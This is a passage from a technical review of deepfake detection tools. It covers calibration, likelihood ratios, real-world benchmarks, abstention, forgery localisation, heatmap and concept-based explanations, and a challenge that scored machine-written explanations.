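Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, ran three detectors on fakes from about 20 generators, 61 combinations in all. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the raw scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.58 and correlated strongly with how poorly the detector separated fakes from genuine frames. He then fitted a calibrator for one detector on six familiar generators and applied it unchanged to 21. The average ECE was 0.033 on generators where the detector's AUC was above 85%, but 0.451 where it was below 60%. An ECE of 0.451 could mean that about 85% of the files with an average score of 0.4 were fake.

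About 100 labelled frames from the new generator were enough to reduce the typical error to between 0.03 and 0.05. This is encouraging for a bank or platform that sees many fakes of the same kind, but much less so for an editor with one video from an unknown source. Recalibration also can't make a weak detector informative. If the detector's scores are no better than guessing, a good calibrator gives every file nearly the same score, close to the share of fakes in the calibration set. That share was about 83% in Biswas's tests, so even his recalibrated scores would need adjusting before a bank could use them.

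Compression and editing can shift the scores of genuine files too, so a threshold chosen on one collection may produce many more false alarms on another. In *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), published detectors set for a 5% false positive rate flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of genuine political footage. If the detectors still caught the same share of fakes, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be only a third to a half of what was intended.

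The evidence on unfamiliar faces is mixed. An earlier version of Biswas's study reported worse calibration for some demographic groups, but the gaps disappeared when he corrected an error in how his software grouped tied scores. With only 70 people in the data, he could not rule out smaller differences. Even if scores are equally well calibrated for each group, false positive rates can differ because fakes may be more common in one group than another.

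In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) retrained audio detectors on recordings in several languages, but their average accuracy was still about 7% lower on non-English recordings than on English ones. Background music lowered accuracy by 18% and made the detectors miss more fakes. Forgers often add music, so a low score for a recording with background music is poor evidence that it is genuine.

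### Tests on media from real use

Chandra and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of detectors on deepfakes that people had met online. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on the older test sets their developers had used, and many did close to no better than guessing. The best commercial tools correctly labelled 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers labelled some recordings as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

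*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and genuine media, all posted between 2018 and September 2025. Fact-checkers or news media had verified each one. Reality Defender, a commercial tool, labelled 93.5% of the images correctly, but four of the nine image tools scored below 65%. On video, Incode scored 77%, AI or Not 75% and Hive 45%. About 82% of the videos were fake, so labelling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of these three tools.

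Such a program has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because it flags fake and genuine files equally often. The ratio is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how strong a label is as evidence, and it can be calculated from the published results. AI or Not caught 117 of the 141 fake videos but also flagged 19 of the 32 genuine ones. Hive flagged only three genuine videos but missed 93 fakes. Although AI or Not was far more accurate on this collection, a flag from Hive was stronger evidence that a video was fake. The table gives the likelihood ratios for other results.

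| Test | Fakes caught | Genuine files flagged | Likelihood ratio of "fake" | Alarms that would be right if 1% of files were fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial image tool, Chandra and colleagues | 71% | About 1% | About 65 | About 40% |
| Reality Defender on images, Lin and colleagues | 94% | 13% (4 of 32) | 7.6 | 7% |
| Hive on video, Lin and colleagues | 34% | 9% (3 of 32) | 3.6 | 4% |
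| AI or Not on video, Lin and colleagues | 83% | 59% (19 of 32) | 1.4 | 1.4% |

The last three rows are based on only 32 genuine files each, so one more false alarm would have lowered Hive's ratio from 3.6 to 2.7. The companies have also had more than a year to update their tools. Even so, the table shows that a headline accuracy figure can give readers little information.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that the underlying difficulties remain. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 genuine images chosen to be hard, including face swaps, frames from generated videos and phone photographs with AI edits. Commercial tools typically did best, followed by vision-language models and then open-source detectors. Some systems were good at scoring fakes higher than genuine images but labelled images poorly at the usual threshold of 0.5. Users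 of these systems could get better labels from the same scores by moving the threshold, but Lin and colleagues point out that users rarely have enough files with known labels to find the right threshold.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on newer fakes made under controlled conditions rather than collected from the web. They used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 silent five-second clips of people speaking, and compared these with 271 real clips. Nine open detectors had AUCs between 44% and 70%. One fell from 94.3% on an older collection of face swaps to 49.8%, no better than guessing. All nine were trained on a 2019 dataset of altered faces, so the results show how badly detectors with old training data can perform, but are weaker evidence about commercial tools that companies update regularly. Human viewers did little better. They recognised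 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly judged 24% of the real clips to be fake, so a viewer's verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2.

### A committee of algorithms for Canadian courts

One response to unreliable detectors is to combine several. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the research institute CIFAR launched a Canadian project, with $700,000 over two years, to build a free, open-source tool for courts. Its directors are Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto. According to paNOW's *Real or fake?* (2025), Grossman considered the existing commercial tools opaque and largely unreliable, with frequent false positives and a bias against non-native English speakers. Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution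 network is designing a framework* reports that she hoped to help people such as a family-court judge deciding whether someone has altered a simple recording.

The team built a system in which several leading algorithms vote on whether AI generated a file. Grossman has tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to help. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) quotes her calling it a "wicked technical problem". Files lose data each time people share them, and the original may be gone by the time a case reaches court three years later.

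Majority voting works well if the detectors make independent errors. Suppose five such detectors each correctly label 80% of fake files and 80% of genuine ones. The majority is then right 94% of the time. Each vote for "fake" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each vote for "real" has a ratio of 1/4. A unanimous verdict of "fake" therefore has a ratio of 4^5 = 1,024, but a three-to-two verdict of "fake" has a ratio of only 4, the same as a single vote for "fake". Reporting only the majority decision would hide this difference.

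Real detectors often learn from the same datasets and rely on similar traces, so compression may mislead several of them at once. A unanimous vote is then worth much less than 1,024, and finding its true value requires testing the whole committee. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues also object that voting systems tend to be opaque, because the final score does not show which traces influenced it (*Don't Guess, Escalate*, 2025).

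Two attempts are too few to show how often Grossman's committee would fail, and it was probably right not to force a verdict when the algorithms disagreed. The project has about a year left, and its next phase will involve police and policymakers. Grossman told The Canadian Press that her team had become "more modest" about a single tool being the answer, and that someone would still have to testify to the reasons for a conclusion.

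### When a tool should give no answer

A detector can also abstain when the evidence is weak. The simplest way is to set two thresholds. For example, it could label files above 0.95 "fake" and those below 0.05 "real", and give no verdict on the rest. Boato and colleagues think forensic tools should report a calibrated confidence with each verdict and abstain when the evidence is insufficient or their components disagree. For voice evidence, Malinka and colleagues recommend calling a recording's origin inconclusive unless examiners have a detector validated and calibrated for similar conditions.

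Their own study shows why this could help. In a separate listening test, two examiners had to label every sentence genuine or synthetic. In Czech, one correctly labelled all 16 sentences from fully genuine recordings but only four of the 16 from complete ElevenLabs clones. The other correctly labelled all 16 cloned sentences but called 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic. Between them they made 46 errors across the Czech recordings, 44 with low certainty and two with medium certainty. If they had abstained whenever their certainty was low, they would have avoided those 44 errors but lost any correct answers they gave with low certainty.

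Software is less reliable in this respect, because its score can indicate high confidence when it is wrong. If a new generator's fakes all score 0.02, a rule based on the score will label them all "real". Biswas found that the average uncertainty across a batch of scores could be used to identify the generators on which his calibrator failed, without needing labels. A platform could use this average to send suspicious batches to human reviewers, but it does not help someone with a single file.

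Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes abstention more precise. Developers use labelled files to find which scores are unusual for fakes and which are unusual for genuine files. The tool then returns every label the score does not rule out, so its output might be "fake", "real" or "either". Developers can set the tool so that the correct label is missing for at most about 5% of files, provided new files come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

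Boato and colleagues describe the 5% error limit as a guarantee for the files that receive a verdict, but in its basic form it covers all files together. Suppose the tool answers "either" for 500 of 1,000 files. Those answers are never wrong, so all 50 permitted errors could fall among the other 500, where the error rate would then be 10%. The guarantee also fails when a new generator appears, because the files the guarantee was based on included none of that generator's fakes.

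Abstaining also has drawbacks, which may affect some groups more than others. A bank whose detector often gives no answer on dark or low-quality videos will send more people with cheap phones to a branch. The tool should at least report why it abstained, so that users know what to do next. Incode, for instance, rejects files in which it finds no face or only a very small one, and a user can then submit a clearer copy. Users need other evidence when the score is borderline and another tool when the language is unsupported.

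### Which faults an explanation could repair

Good explanations could reduce the bank's false alarms. Suppose every alarm came with a marked region, and staff could use it to dismiss 90% of the false alarms while keeping 95% of the true ones. About 1,998 false alarms and 903 true ones would remain, so 31% of the remaining alarms would be correct, up from 4.5%. The base rate would still be 0.1%, but the detector's likelihood ratio of 47.5 would be multiplied by the staff check's ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5.

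However, the check has to add information that the score doesn't already contain. If staff see a red patch on a customer's cheek and take it as confirmation, they have counted the detector's evidence twice. They add information if they recognise that a phone's beauty filter caused the patch, or find that the customer's ear disappears between two frames. The figure of 9.5 would also have to come from a test in which staff judged files already known to be real or fake, with the explanations in front of them.

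Localisation could also show an editor whether an AI edit matters, as it could have with Khanna's photograph. Better calibration would not help here, because even a score that accurately reflected how often such pictures contain AI edits would not show what AI had changed.

Missed fakes are harder to catch this way. In the bank's example, 50 fakes pass along with 979,020 genuine videos, and the detector marks no suspicious region in any of the fakes. Finding them takes a better detector or a different kind of check, such as calling a number the bank already trusts.

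When scores fail on a new generator, the remedy is labelled files from that generator. The explanations may fail along with the scores. Biswas tested whether the regions that heatmaps marked as important had the most influence on two of his detectors. The heatmaps were least faithful on the generators that the detectors handled worst, with a correlation of 0.94 between faithfulness and AUC. An editor with a video from an unfamiliar generator could therefore get both a misleading score and a misleading heatmap.

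## How forensic tools locate and describe a forgery

The heatmaps Biswas tested come from detectors trained only to tell fake files from genuine ones. Other tools learn from examples of explanations, such as outlines of altered areas or written descriptions of flaws. The table compares the four main methods.

| Method | Input | What it learns from | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | A picture, sometimes with a noise pattern computed from it | Edited pictures with the altered area outlined | A mask of the altered area | Misses unfamiliar edits, and edits in which AI recomputed the whole picture |
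| Attribution | A picture and a finished detector | Nothing beyond the detector's own training | A heatmap of influence on the score | The influential area may not be the altered one |
| Named concepts | A picture of a face | "Real" and "fake" labels, plus the visible defects noted for each fake | A value for each defect, from which the verdict follows | Cannot report a defect that is not on its short list |
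| Written rationale | A file and a question | Descriptions by people or by other AI models | Sentences, sometimes tied to regions | Can describe a flaw that is not there |

### Finding a break in the camera noise

When a forger cuts a pistol out of one photograph and pastes it into another, faint traces of the camera and software that produced the first photograph move with it. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for locating forged regions that searches for these foreign traces, using only the picture as input. One network computes a noise fingerprint, which is an image the same size as the picture in which the scene has mostly disappeared and the traces stand out.

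To train that network, Guillaro and colleagues collected 24,757 unedited photographs from 1,475 camera models. They applied random combinations of resizing, compression and changes in brightness or contrast to these, out of 512 possible combinations, and took small squares from the results. They trained the network to produce similar fingerprints for two squares only if both had the same camera model, position in the frame and editing history. This training needs no forgeries. A pasted pistol will often differ from its surroundings in all three respects. For example, JPEG compression leaves a faint grid of blocks eight pixels wide, and the grid inside a pasted area usually doesn't line up with the grid around it.

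A second network takes the picture and the fingerprint and gives every pixel an anomaly value between 0 and 1. It learns from genuine pictures and from forged ones that come with a mask of the altered area. Altered pixels are much rarer than genuine ones, so a mistake on an altered pixel counts five times as much in training as one on a genuine pixel.

Genuine areas can have unusual noise too, so TruFor adds a confidence map. During training the developers know which pixels someone altered, and they can compute how far each anomaly value deserves trust:

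t = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g × a

Here a is the anomaly value, and g is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for a genuine one. If a is 0.9, t is 0.9 for an altered pixel and 0.1 for a genuine one. Another part of the network learns to predict t for new pictures, where g is unknown.

Finally, TruFor computes an overall score from the maximum, minimum, average and mean square of the anomaly map, weighted by confidence, and the same four statistics for the confidence map. In one test, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 50.5% when the score used only the anomaly map's maximum, although AUC fell only from 99.6% to 97.4%. Most forged pictures still had a higher maximum than genuine ones, but almost every genuine picture probably also had a few pixels above the threshold. Guillaro and colleagues advise users to consult the anomaly map only if the overall score indicates a forgery, because in a genuine picture the map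 shows only random irregularities.

### How closely a mask fits

Suppose the pasted pistol covers 1,000 pixels. A tool marks 1,200 pixels, and 800 of them belong to the pistol. It has wrongly marked 400 pixels and missed 200. Researchers usually report one of two overlap scores:

IoU = 800 / (800 + 400 + 200) = 0.57

F1 = (2 × 800) / (1,000 + 1,200) = 0.73

IoU, or "intersection over union", divides the overlap between the marked and altered regions by all the pixels that belong to either region. F1 combines precision, the share of marked pixels that are right (67%), with recall, the share of altered pixels that the tool found (80%). For a single picture, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so each score can be calculated from the other, and F1 is higher unless the fit is perfect or there is no overlap. Comparing two tools therefore requires figures that use the same measure. Freitter, Fischinger and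 colleagues (2026) point out in *DINO-FIL* that when the scores are averaged over many pictures, IoU and F1 can rank two tools in opposite orders.

A score is also less impressive when the altered area is large. A tool that marked the whole frame, and so located nothing, would get an F1 of 0.67 if the forger had altered half of the picture, but about 0.10 if the forger had altered 5% of it.

Neither measure works for genuine pictures, because they have no altered region for a tool's marks to overlap with. A tool could therefore score well on forgeries and still mark something in every genuine photograph. To check for this, Freitter and colleagues separately report the share of genuine pictures in which no pixel exceeds the threshold. An editor or insurer should ask for this figure as well as the tool's score on forgeries.

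TruFor's average F1 across eight test sets was 0.70 with a fixed threshold of 0.5. It rose to 0.79 when Guillaro and colleagues picked the best threshold for each picture, but a user could not do that without already knowing the correct mask.

### Edits that recompute every pixel

AI editing has weakened TruFor's assumption that the unedited part of a picture keeps its original noise. In text-guided inpainting, a user selects an area and types what should appear there. Some programs paste only the new area back into the original photograph. Others return the generator's whole output, which has been converted to a compressed representation and back. This removes the camera's noise even outside the selected area, where the scene looks the same apart from slight changes in details such as teeth or a beard.

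*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested localisation tools on both kinds of edit. Its full dataset contains 271,788 manipulated versions of 3,124 photographs. TruFor's average F1 was 0.75 when the program had pasted the new area back and 0.14 when it had regenerated the whole picture. CAT-Net, which relies on JPEG traces, fell from 0.89 to 0.02. The forged object could look equally convincing in both cases, and a user with only the finished file may not know which kind of program the forger used.

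Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, tried to repair this by replacing TruFor's camera fingerprint with a generator fingerprint. They trained it on two kinds of matching pairs:

- They had three generators each edit part of a real photograph, then paired squares from outside the edited area with the same squares in the original. Training gave both versions similar fingerprints, which taught the network to ignore the effects of recomputing a genuine area.
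- They took pictures that a generator had made and had the same generator repaint part of them. Training again gave the old and new versions similar fingerprints, because both carry that generator's traces.

The training also pushed apart genuine and generated squares whose fingerprints were hard to distinguish. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos then put each fingerprint into TruFor in turn and retrained the rest of TruFor on regenerated pictures. For random rectangles that the generator Flux dev had filled in, F1 rose from 46% with the camera fingerprint to 74% with the new one. For similar edits by the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, F1 rose only from 23% to 25%.

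The new version sometimes marked a prominent object that nobody had altered. Mareen and colleagues found signs of the same bias in the original TruFor. On Flux dev edits pasted back into the original photograph by a program, TruFor's F1 was 0.73 when the altered area followed an object and 0.58 when it was a random rectangle. Training sets contain many altered objects, so a network can learn to mark objects in general. In the café photograph, such a tool might mark the man's genuine cup and miss the pistol, which would be worse for an editor than having no mask.

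### Newer localisers and what an empty mask means

Freitter and colleagues built DINO-FIL, which does not use a special noise fingerprint. It starts from DINOv3, a large vision network that other researchers had trained on unlabeled pictures. It merges features from four depths of that network into one map, because the earlier layers keep more local detail and the later ones represent more of the content. They trained DINO-FIL on 206,065 pictures with masks. They report that it outperformed TruFor and another DINO-based tool on average and on four of five test sets, one of which came from the same collection as its training pictures.

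DINO-FIL's mask is coarser than it looks because DINOv3 divides a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For an input 512 pixels wide, DINO-FIL computes a grid of 32 by 32 values and then enlarges it. A pistol of 1,000 pixels would cover the area of about four squares. Results improved substantially when Freitter and colleagues used pictures at twice that input width, so a newsroom that runs such a tool on a small copy from social media will probably get worse masks.

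Some of the advantage of newer tools comes from their training data. In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained TruFor's design on a broader collection that included both traditional and AI edits. Its average F1 on 12 other datasets was 0.56, up from 0.42 when it was trained on one older set. On AutoSplice, a collection of AI-edited pictures, F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.92, but on NIST16, a collection of older kinds of forgery, it fell from 0.32 to 0.16. Retraining for new edits can therefore reduce accuracy on old ones. Mareen and colleagues likewise found that tools retrained on the output of one generator did well on that generator and badly on others.

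Dou and colleagues also examined how localisers fail on unfamiliar kinds of edit. The tools mostly missed altered pixels and seldom marked genuine ones. A mark is therefore better evidence that an area was altered than a missing mark is that it is genuine. Officers looking for clues in an abuse picture cannot assume that an object, such as a carrier bag, is real because the tool left it unmarked.

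### When no genuine part remains

Guillaro and colleagues acknowledge that TruFor cannot detect fully generated pictures. TruFor looks for areas whose traces differ from the rest of the picture, but every area of a generated picture has the same origin. The correct mask would cover the whole picture, so it would add nothing to the label "fake".

A tool can still mark part of a generated picture, but the mark does not separate real parts of the scene from invented ones. It may show a visible flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, or an area that strongly influenced the score. If the generator started from a genuine file that still exists, the mark may show where the picture differs most from that file. A user could easily misread any of these marks as separating real from fake. For example, an editor who saw only the hand marked might conclude that the rest of the photograph was authentic.

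A real photograph that AI has edited and regenerated is harder to classify. Every pixel may have changed, but only the selected area shows new content. Freitter et al. and Mareen et al. both treat that area as the correct mask, which is the more useful choice for an editor or an insurer. But a current detector may label such a picture fake while TruFor marks almost nothing, and a picture generated from scratch could give the same two results.

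### How a heatmap measures influence

Attribution methods start from a finished detector and ask which parts of the file affected its score. Kundu, Balachandran and Roy-Chowdhury (2025) note in *TruthLens* that most visual explanations of deepfake detectors use one such method, Grad-CAM, which dates from 2017. It suits networks that turn a picture into a stack of feature maps, small grids in which a high value means that a certain pattern is present at that place. The calculation has four steps:

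1. The software runs the picture through the detector and saves the last stack of feature maps.
2. It works backwards from the score to find how much the score would change if each value in each map rose very slightly. The average for a map becomes that map's weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces any negative total with zero.
4. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

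In symbols:

w_k = average over all cells of ∂s / ∂A_k

heat = max(0, Σ w_k A_k)

Here, s is the detector's score for "fake" (usually before conversion to a number between 0 and 1), A_k is the k-th feature map, and w_k is its weight.

Suppose a detector has only two maps of four cells each. The first has a value of 4 at the bottom left and a weight of 0.5. The second has a value of 3 at the top right and 2 at the bottom left, with a weight of −0.5. All other values are zero. The total at the bottom left is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the heatmap shows that cell in red. The total at the top right is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. The top right had the larger effect on the score, but it pushed the score towards "real", so the method replaces its total with zero and the heatmap leaves it blank.

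This calculation uses neither a mask nor an original photograph, so the red covers the altered area only if the detector relies on that area. Nebioglu and colleagues found that most current detectors do not rely on it. In the café photograph, the red might fall on the man's jacket instead of the pistol if the fabric carried the strongest processing traces.

The smooth edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap can also mislead. A common type of network reduces a picture 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the soft outline comes from enlarging the grid. Kundu and colleagues criticise Grad-CAM for often highlighting coarse or irrelevant areas. Programs also commonly scale the colours so that the highest value in each heatmap is red, which means a genuine photograph with a score of 0.03 can have as red a patch as a fake with a score of 0.97.

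Grad-CAM needs no extra training data and works on many detectors already in use. It may be more useful to developers than to editors. If its heatmaps keep highlighting a channel's logo, the developers have probably found a fault in their training set.

### A verdict that passes through named defects

Unlike Grad-CAM, the detector described in *DF-CBM* names specific flaws, because it must compute a value for each of six facial defects before it can reach a verdict. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because the last step receives only those six values.

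The developers took the vocabulary from written descriptions in three deepfake datasets. A language model broke the descriptions into short cues, such as distortions of the mouth or inconsistencies along a boundary, and merged those that meant the same thing. It also assigned each cue to the parts of the face where it could plausibly occur. The developers then dropped any cue with fewer than 750 training examples, which left six.

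For a new picture, one network outlines the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts of the face, along with the borders between them. Another divides the picture into 256 patches and computes features for each. For every defect, the detector combines features mainly from the patches in its assigned areas and computes a value between 0 and 1. The verdict then comes from a weighted sum, as in the detector that Lee and colleagues built, but this sum has only six terms and a constant:

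z = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b

Here c₁ to c₆ are the values of the six defects. The detector learns from "real" and "fake" labels and from the defects that the datasets list for each picture. People who describe a fake do not list every flaw in it, so training gives little weight to the defects they leave out.

A person can change one of the six values and recompute the verdict. Suppose a mouth defect has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, an eye defect has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 1.5, the other four values are zero, and the constant is −1.5. The sum is 1.8 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.6, which converts to a score of 0.65, or "fake". Lowering the mouth value to 0.05 reduces the sum to −1.1 and the score to 0.25, or "real", so the verdict depended on the mouth. An examiner who could see that a scar had caused the supposed defect would have a specific reason to overrule the detector.

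The developers tried such changes on pictures that the detector had misclassified. They switched a defect off by setting it near the bottom of the range seen in training, and on by setting it near the top. In the examples they show, the verdict was then correct. But the developers knew the right answer and adjusted every defect to favor it, so the examples show how the mechanism works, not whether a reviewer who didn't know the answer would correct the same mistakes.

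The design is less accurate than the best opaque detectors. On eight face-manipulation methods absent from its training, it had an average AUC of 89.7%, compared with 97.8% for the strongest rival. The developers' results suggest that something other than the bottleneck, which they blame, causes this gap. When they removed the bottleneck and kept the rest of the design, the AUC fell to 88.4%.

The more serious limitation is that the method can describe only six facial defects. It cannot describe a pistol on a table, and a face swap with none of the six defects would probably pass as real. People can inspect the weighted sum, but the networks that compute the six values are as opaque as any other detector. A high mouth value means that something in or near the mouth raised it, but not necessarily a real distortion.

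### Training a model to write reasons

Vision-language models can describe a much wider range of flaws. TruthLens (Kundu and colleagues) combines two image encoders. One was trained on images with text and represents the overall scene in a form that a language model can use. The other was trained on images alone and captures fine detail better, but the language model cannot use its features directly.

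Training therefore takes two stages. In the first, a small adapter learns to translate the second encoder's features, using about 558,000 captioned pictures unrelated to forgery, while the language model stays fixed. In the second, the adapter and the language model learn together from questions and answers about fakes. These come from one dataset of altered faces and another of fully generated video, so a user can ask about a whole scene or only whether the nose looks real.

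Both stages train the model to predict the next word of a reference answer, given a picture, a question and the beginning of that answer. If the reference answer is "The image is fake because the left eyebrow is blurred", the model learns to produce the verdict and the reason as parts of one sentence. This training doesn't check whether the model used the eyebrow to reach the verdict. A model can also lower its errors by learning which flaws people usually mention, since blurred eyebrows may be a good guess for many altered faces. Kundu and colleagues report that TruthLens was 2% to 14% more accurate at detection than earlier systems.

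### Inspecting regions before the verdict

In *Look Before You Judge*, Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which existing vision-language models work, without training them further. Their method uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to each word the model produces.

The software has the model write an answer about the picture. It then blurs a copy slightly, runs the same answer through the model with the blurred copy, and compares the attention weights from the two runs. Where attention drops, the model was using fine detail that the blur removed. The software keeps the areas with the largest drops and groups neighbouring ones into up to three regions.

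Next, it asks the model to examine one region at a time and report any irregularity and how strong the evidence is, without giving a verdict. It discards weak or repeated observations. The model then receives the whole picture again, with the remaining observations as tentative clues, and decides whether the picture is fake.

Chen and colleagues tried this on five models. InternVL-3.5-8B gained the most accuracy, rising from 41.8% to 54.6% on TriDF, a test set that lists the visible flaws in each fake. Of the flaws it named, the share not on the list fell from 97% to 64%. Part of that fall reflects better detection, because any fake that a model calls authentic gets the worst possible score on this measure. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a stronger model, hardly changed (69.7% before and after).

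Further tests with InternVL-3.5-8B help to separate the effects of prompting and attention. Prompting the model to look for evidence before judging raised accuracy to 51.1% with no change to its attention. Directing its attention to the eyes, nose and mouth of every face gave 51.8%, and choosing regions with the blur test gave the full 54.6%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from looking for evidence first. Attention made more difference to the reasons the model gave. With prompting alone, 85% of the flaws it named were still unsupported, compared with 67% for the fixed facial regions.

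The blur test favours flaws in fine detail and may miss those spread over a large area. In one failure, the model generated an explanation that blur behind a railway line could have come from the camera's focus, and it classified the manipulated picture as authentic. Heavy compression can also remove the detail the test depends on. The method requires access to a model's attention weights, which companies do not provide for most commercial models. Chen and colleagues caution that the regions the method identifies are places to search for evidence and do not show what caused the verdict.

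### Marking part of a sound recording

A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time running from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness showing loudness. *GRIDEX* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to explain why a recording might be synthetic. The system divides the spectrogram into a 4-by-4 grid, and a vision-language model picks the three most suspicious cells. In a four-second clip, each cell covers a quarter of the frequency range for one second.

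The model then receives the same spectrogram, the three cells and a transcript. For each cell, it reports whether it contains speech, whether the anomaly is in the low, middle or high frequencies, and whether the sound is a vowel or a consonant. It adds a sentence about the flaw, for instance that the normally distinct bands of a vowel look smeared.

To train it, Do and colleagues needed recordings in which they knew where the flaws were. They used genuine speech that other researchers had passed through four vocoders, programs that rebuild a sound wave from a compact description of it. The copies have the same speaker, words and timing as the originals, so Do and colleagues could compare the two spectrograms point by point:

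difference = |copy − original| / original

They marked the largest 5% of these differences and used the three cells with the most marks as the correct answer. A large vision-language model wrote the reference sentences, and a second language model checked them. In 83% of cases the sentence agreed with all three recorded facts about the cell, and people corrected the other sentences.

The model first learned to imitate these answers. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it produced several answers, a formula scored each one, and training made the better ones more likely. For the choice of cells, the formula mainly rewarded the number of correct cells, with smaller rewards for the right order and format. For the sentences, it rewarded similarity to the reference text and agreement with the facts the model had just reported.

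The finished system found 38.6% of the correct cells, or about 1.2 of the three in each recording. Choosing at random would find about 0.6, and the best untrained model found 0.7. The system chose the same few cells too often, and wrong choices made the descriptions that followed less accurate. When Do and colleagues gave it the correct cells, 52% of the facts it reported were right, compared with 33% when it found the cells itself.

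The marked cells only show where the copy differs most from the original. They don't show where someone inserted a false word, because the vocoder rebuilt the whole recording. Do and colleagues also note that a large difference is not necessarily audible. This comparison would be hard to extend to text-to-speech or voice conversion, because the timing and intonation may not match any genuine recording.

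GRIDEX only explains recordings that another detector has already flagged, and Do and colleagues say that its output is not independent evidence of a fake. Its format always requires three cells, so if the detector flagged a genuine recording by mistake, GRIDEX would still name three suspicious cells and give a reason for each.

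## Whether machine explanations name the real evidence

A tool like GRIDEX gives a reason for every file, whether or not the reason is right, so someone has to check the explanations separately from the verdicts. Narang and colleagues did this on a large scale in the competition they ran for ACM Multimedia, a computer science conference held in November 2026. The leading systems labelled most pictures correctly but were much worse at naming the evidence.

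### The ACM Multimedia challenge

Contestants could train their systems on 560,000 pictures with known labels and sample explanations. The organisers then ranked the systems on 200,000 hidden pictures, 90,000 genuine and 110,000 fake. The fakes were photographs in which AI had changed something, such as the lettering on a sign or an object on a table. For each picture, a system had to return a label, a detailed explanation and a short one. Labels and explanations each counted for half of the final score.

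Part of the explanation mark came from BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. A text can score well despite a serious mistake. Suppose the reference text for the café photograph is "The pistol casts no shadow on the table, and its edges are sharper than the wood around it." One system returns the same sentence with "cup" instead of "pistol". Almost every word matches, but anyone who believed the sentence would suspect the cup, which is genuine. Another system returns "The gun looks stuck on, because nothing dark falls beneath it and its outline is too crisp." This names the same object and the same two flaws as the reference but shares few of its words.

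The organisers therefore based 60% of the explanation mark on two grounding scores, which measure whether an explanation names the same objects and evidence as the reference. A language model lists the objects each text treats as suspicious and the claims each text makes about them, then checks which items on each list the other text supports. The entity score is the F1 for objects, which combines the share of the system's objects that the reference supports with the share of the reference's objects that the system found. The evidence score is the F1 for claims.

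Suppose a system writes that the pistol has no shadow, the man's hands are too smooth and the cup is distorted. The reference supports one of the three objects the system named, and that is the only object in the reference, so the entity score is 0.50. The reference supports one of the system's three claims and contains one other claim that the system missed, so the evidence score is 0.40. The winning team, Pixel Sleuth, averaged 0.53 and 0.42. Its typical explanation may have been about as good as this one, although a mixture of excellent and worthless explanations could produce the same averages.

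The table shows the five finalists and a team from the University of Ljubljana that came seventh on the public leaderboard.

| Team | Labels (F1) | Similar wording | Same objects | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Sleuth | 0.942 | 0.706 | 0.528 | 0.421 |
| Antvengers | 0.948 | 0.696 | 0.508 | 0.394 |
| MSUteam | 0.934 | 0.700 | 0.499 | 0.393 |
| Team1 | 0.917 | 0.696 | 0.516 | 0.402 |
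| HIT VIRLAB | 0.926 | 0.699 | 0.447 | 0.344 |
| Ljubljana | 0.860 | 0.712 | 0.390 | 0.300 |

The Ljubljana team had the most similar wording of any contestant but the lowest grounding scores in the table. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* describes how the team rewarded its model for similar wording during training. This also raised the evidence score from 0.26 to 0.30 in a test on 10,000 pictures, but the short explanations became more repetitive and overused words such as "sticker" and "doll".

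Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the winning system in *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization*. They started with a general vision-language model and checked its explanations of 1,000 pictures. The model left out important evidence in 68.3% of the explanations and added irrelevant details in 57.7%. It called one football picture fake because a girl's shirt was wrinkled from jumping, although a real shirt would wrinkle too. The evidence in the reference was the ball's outline and the lettering on a banner.

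Imitating the reference texts raised the model's evidence score from 0.34 to 0.42. Xu and colleagues then made worse copies of the references by removing evidence or inserting irrelevant details, and trained the model to prefer the originals. This raised the score to 0.52, so training can clearly improve explanations. They measured these gains on pictures from the public data, however, and the finished system scored only 0.42 on the hidden test. (The team says that its final grounding scores come from 10,000 of the hidden pictures, while the organisers report using all 200,000. If the 10,000 were a random sample, the difference would hardly matter.)

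### Where the reference texts came from

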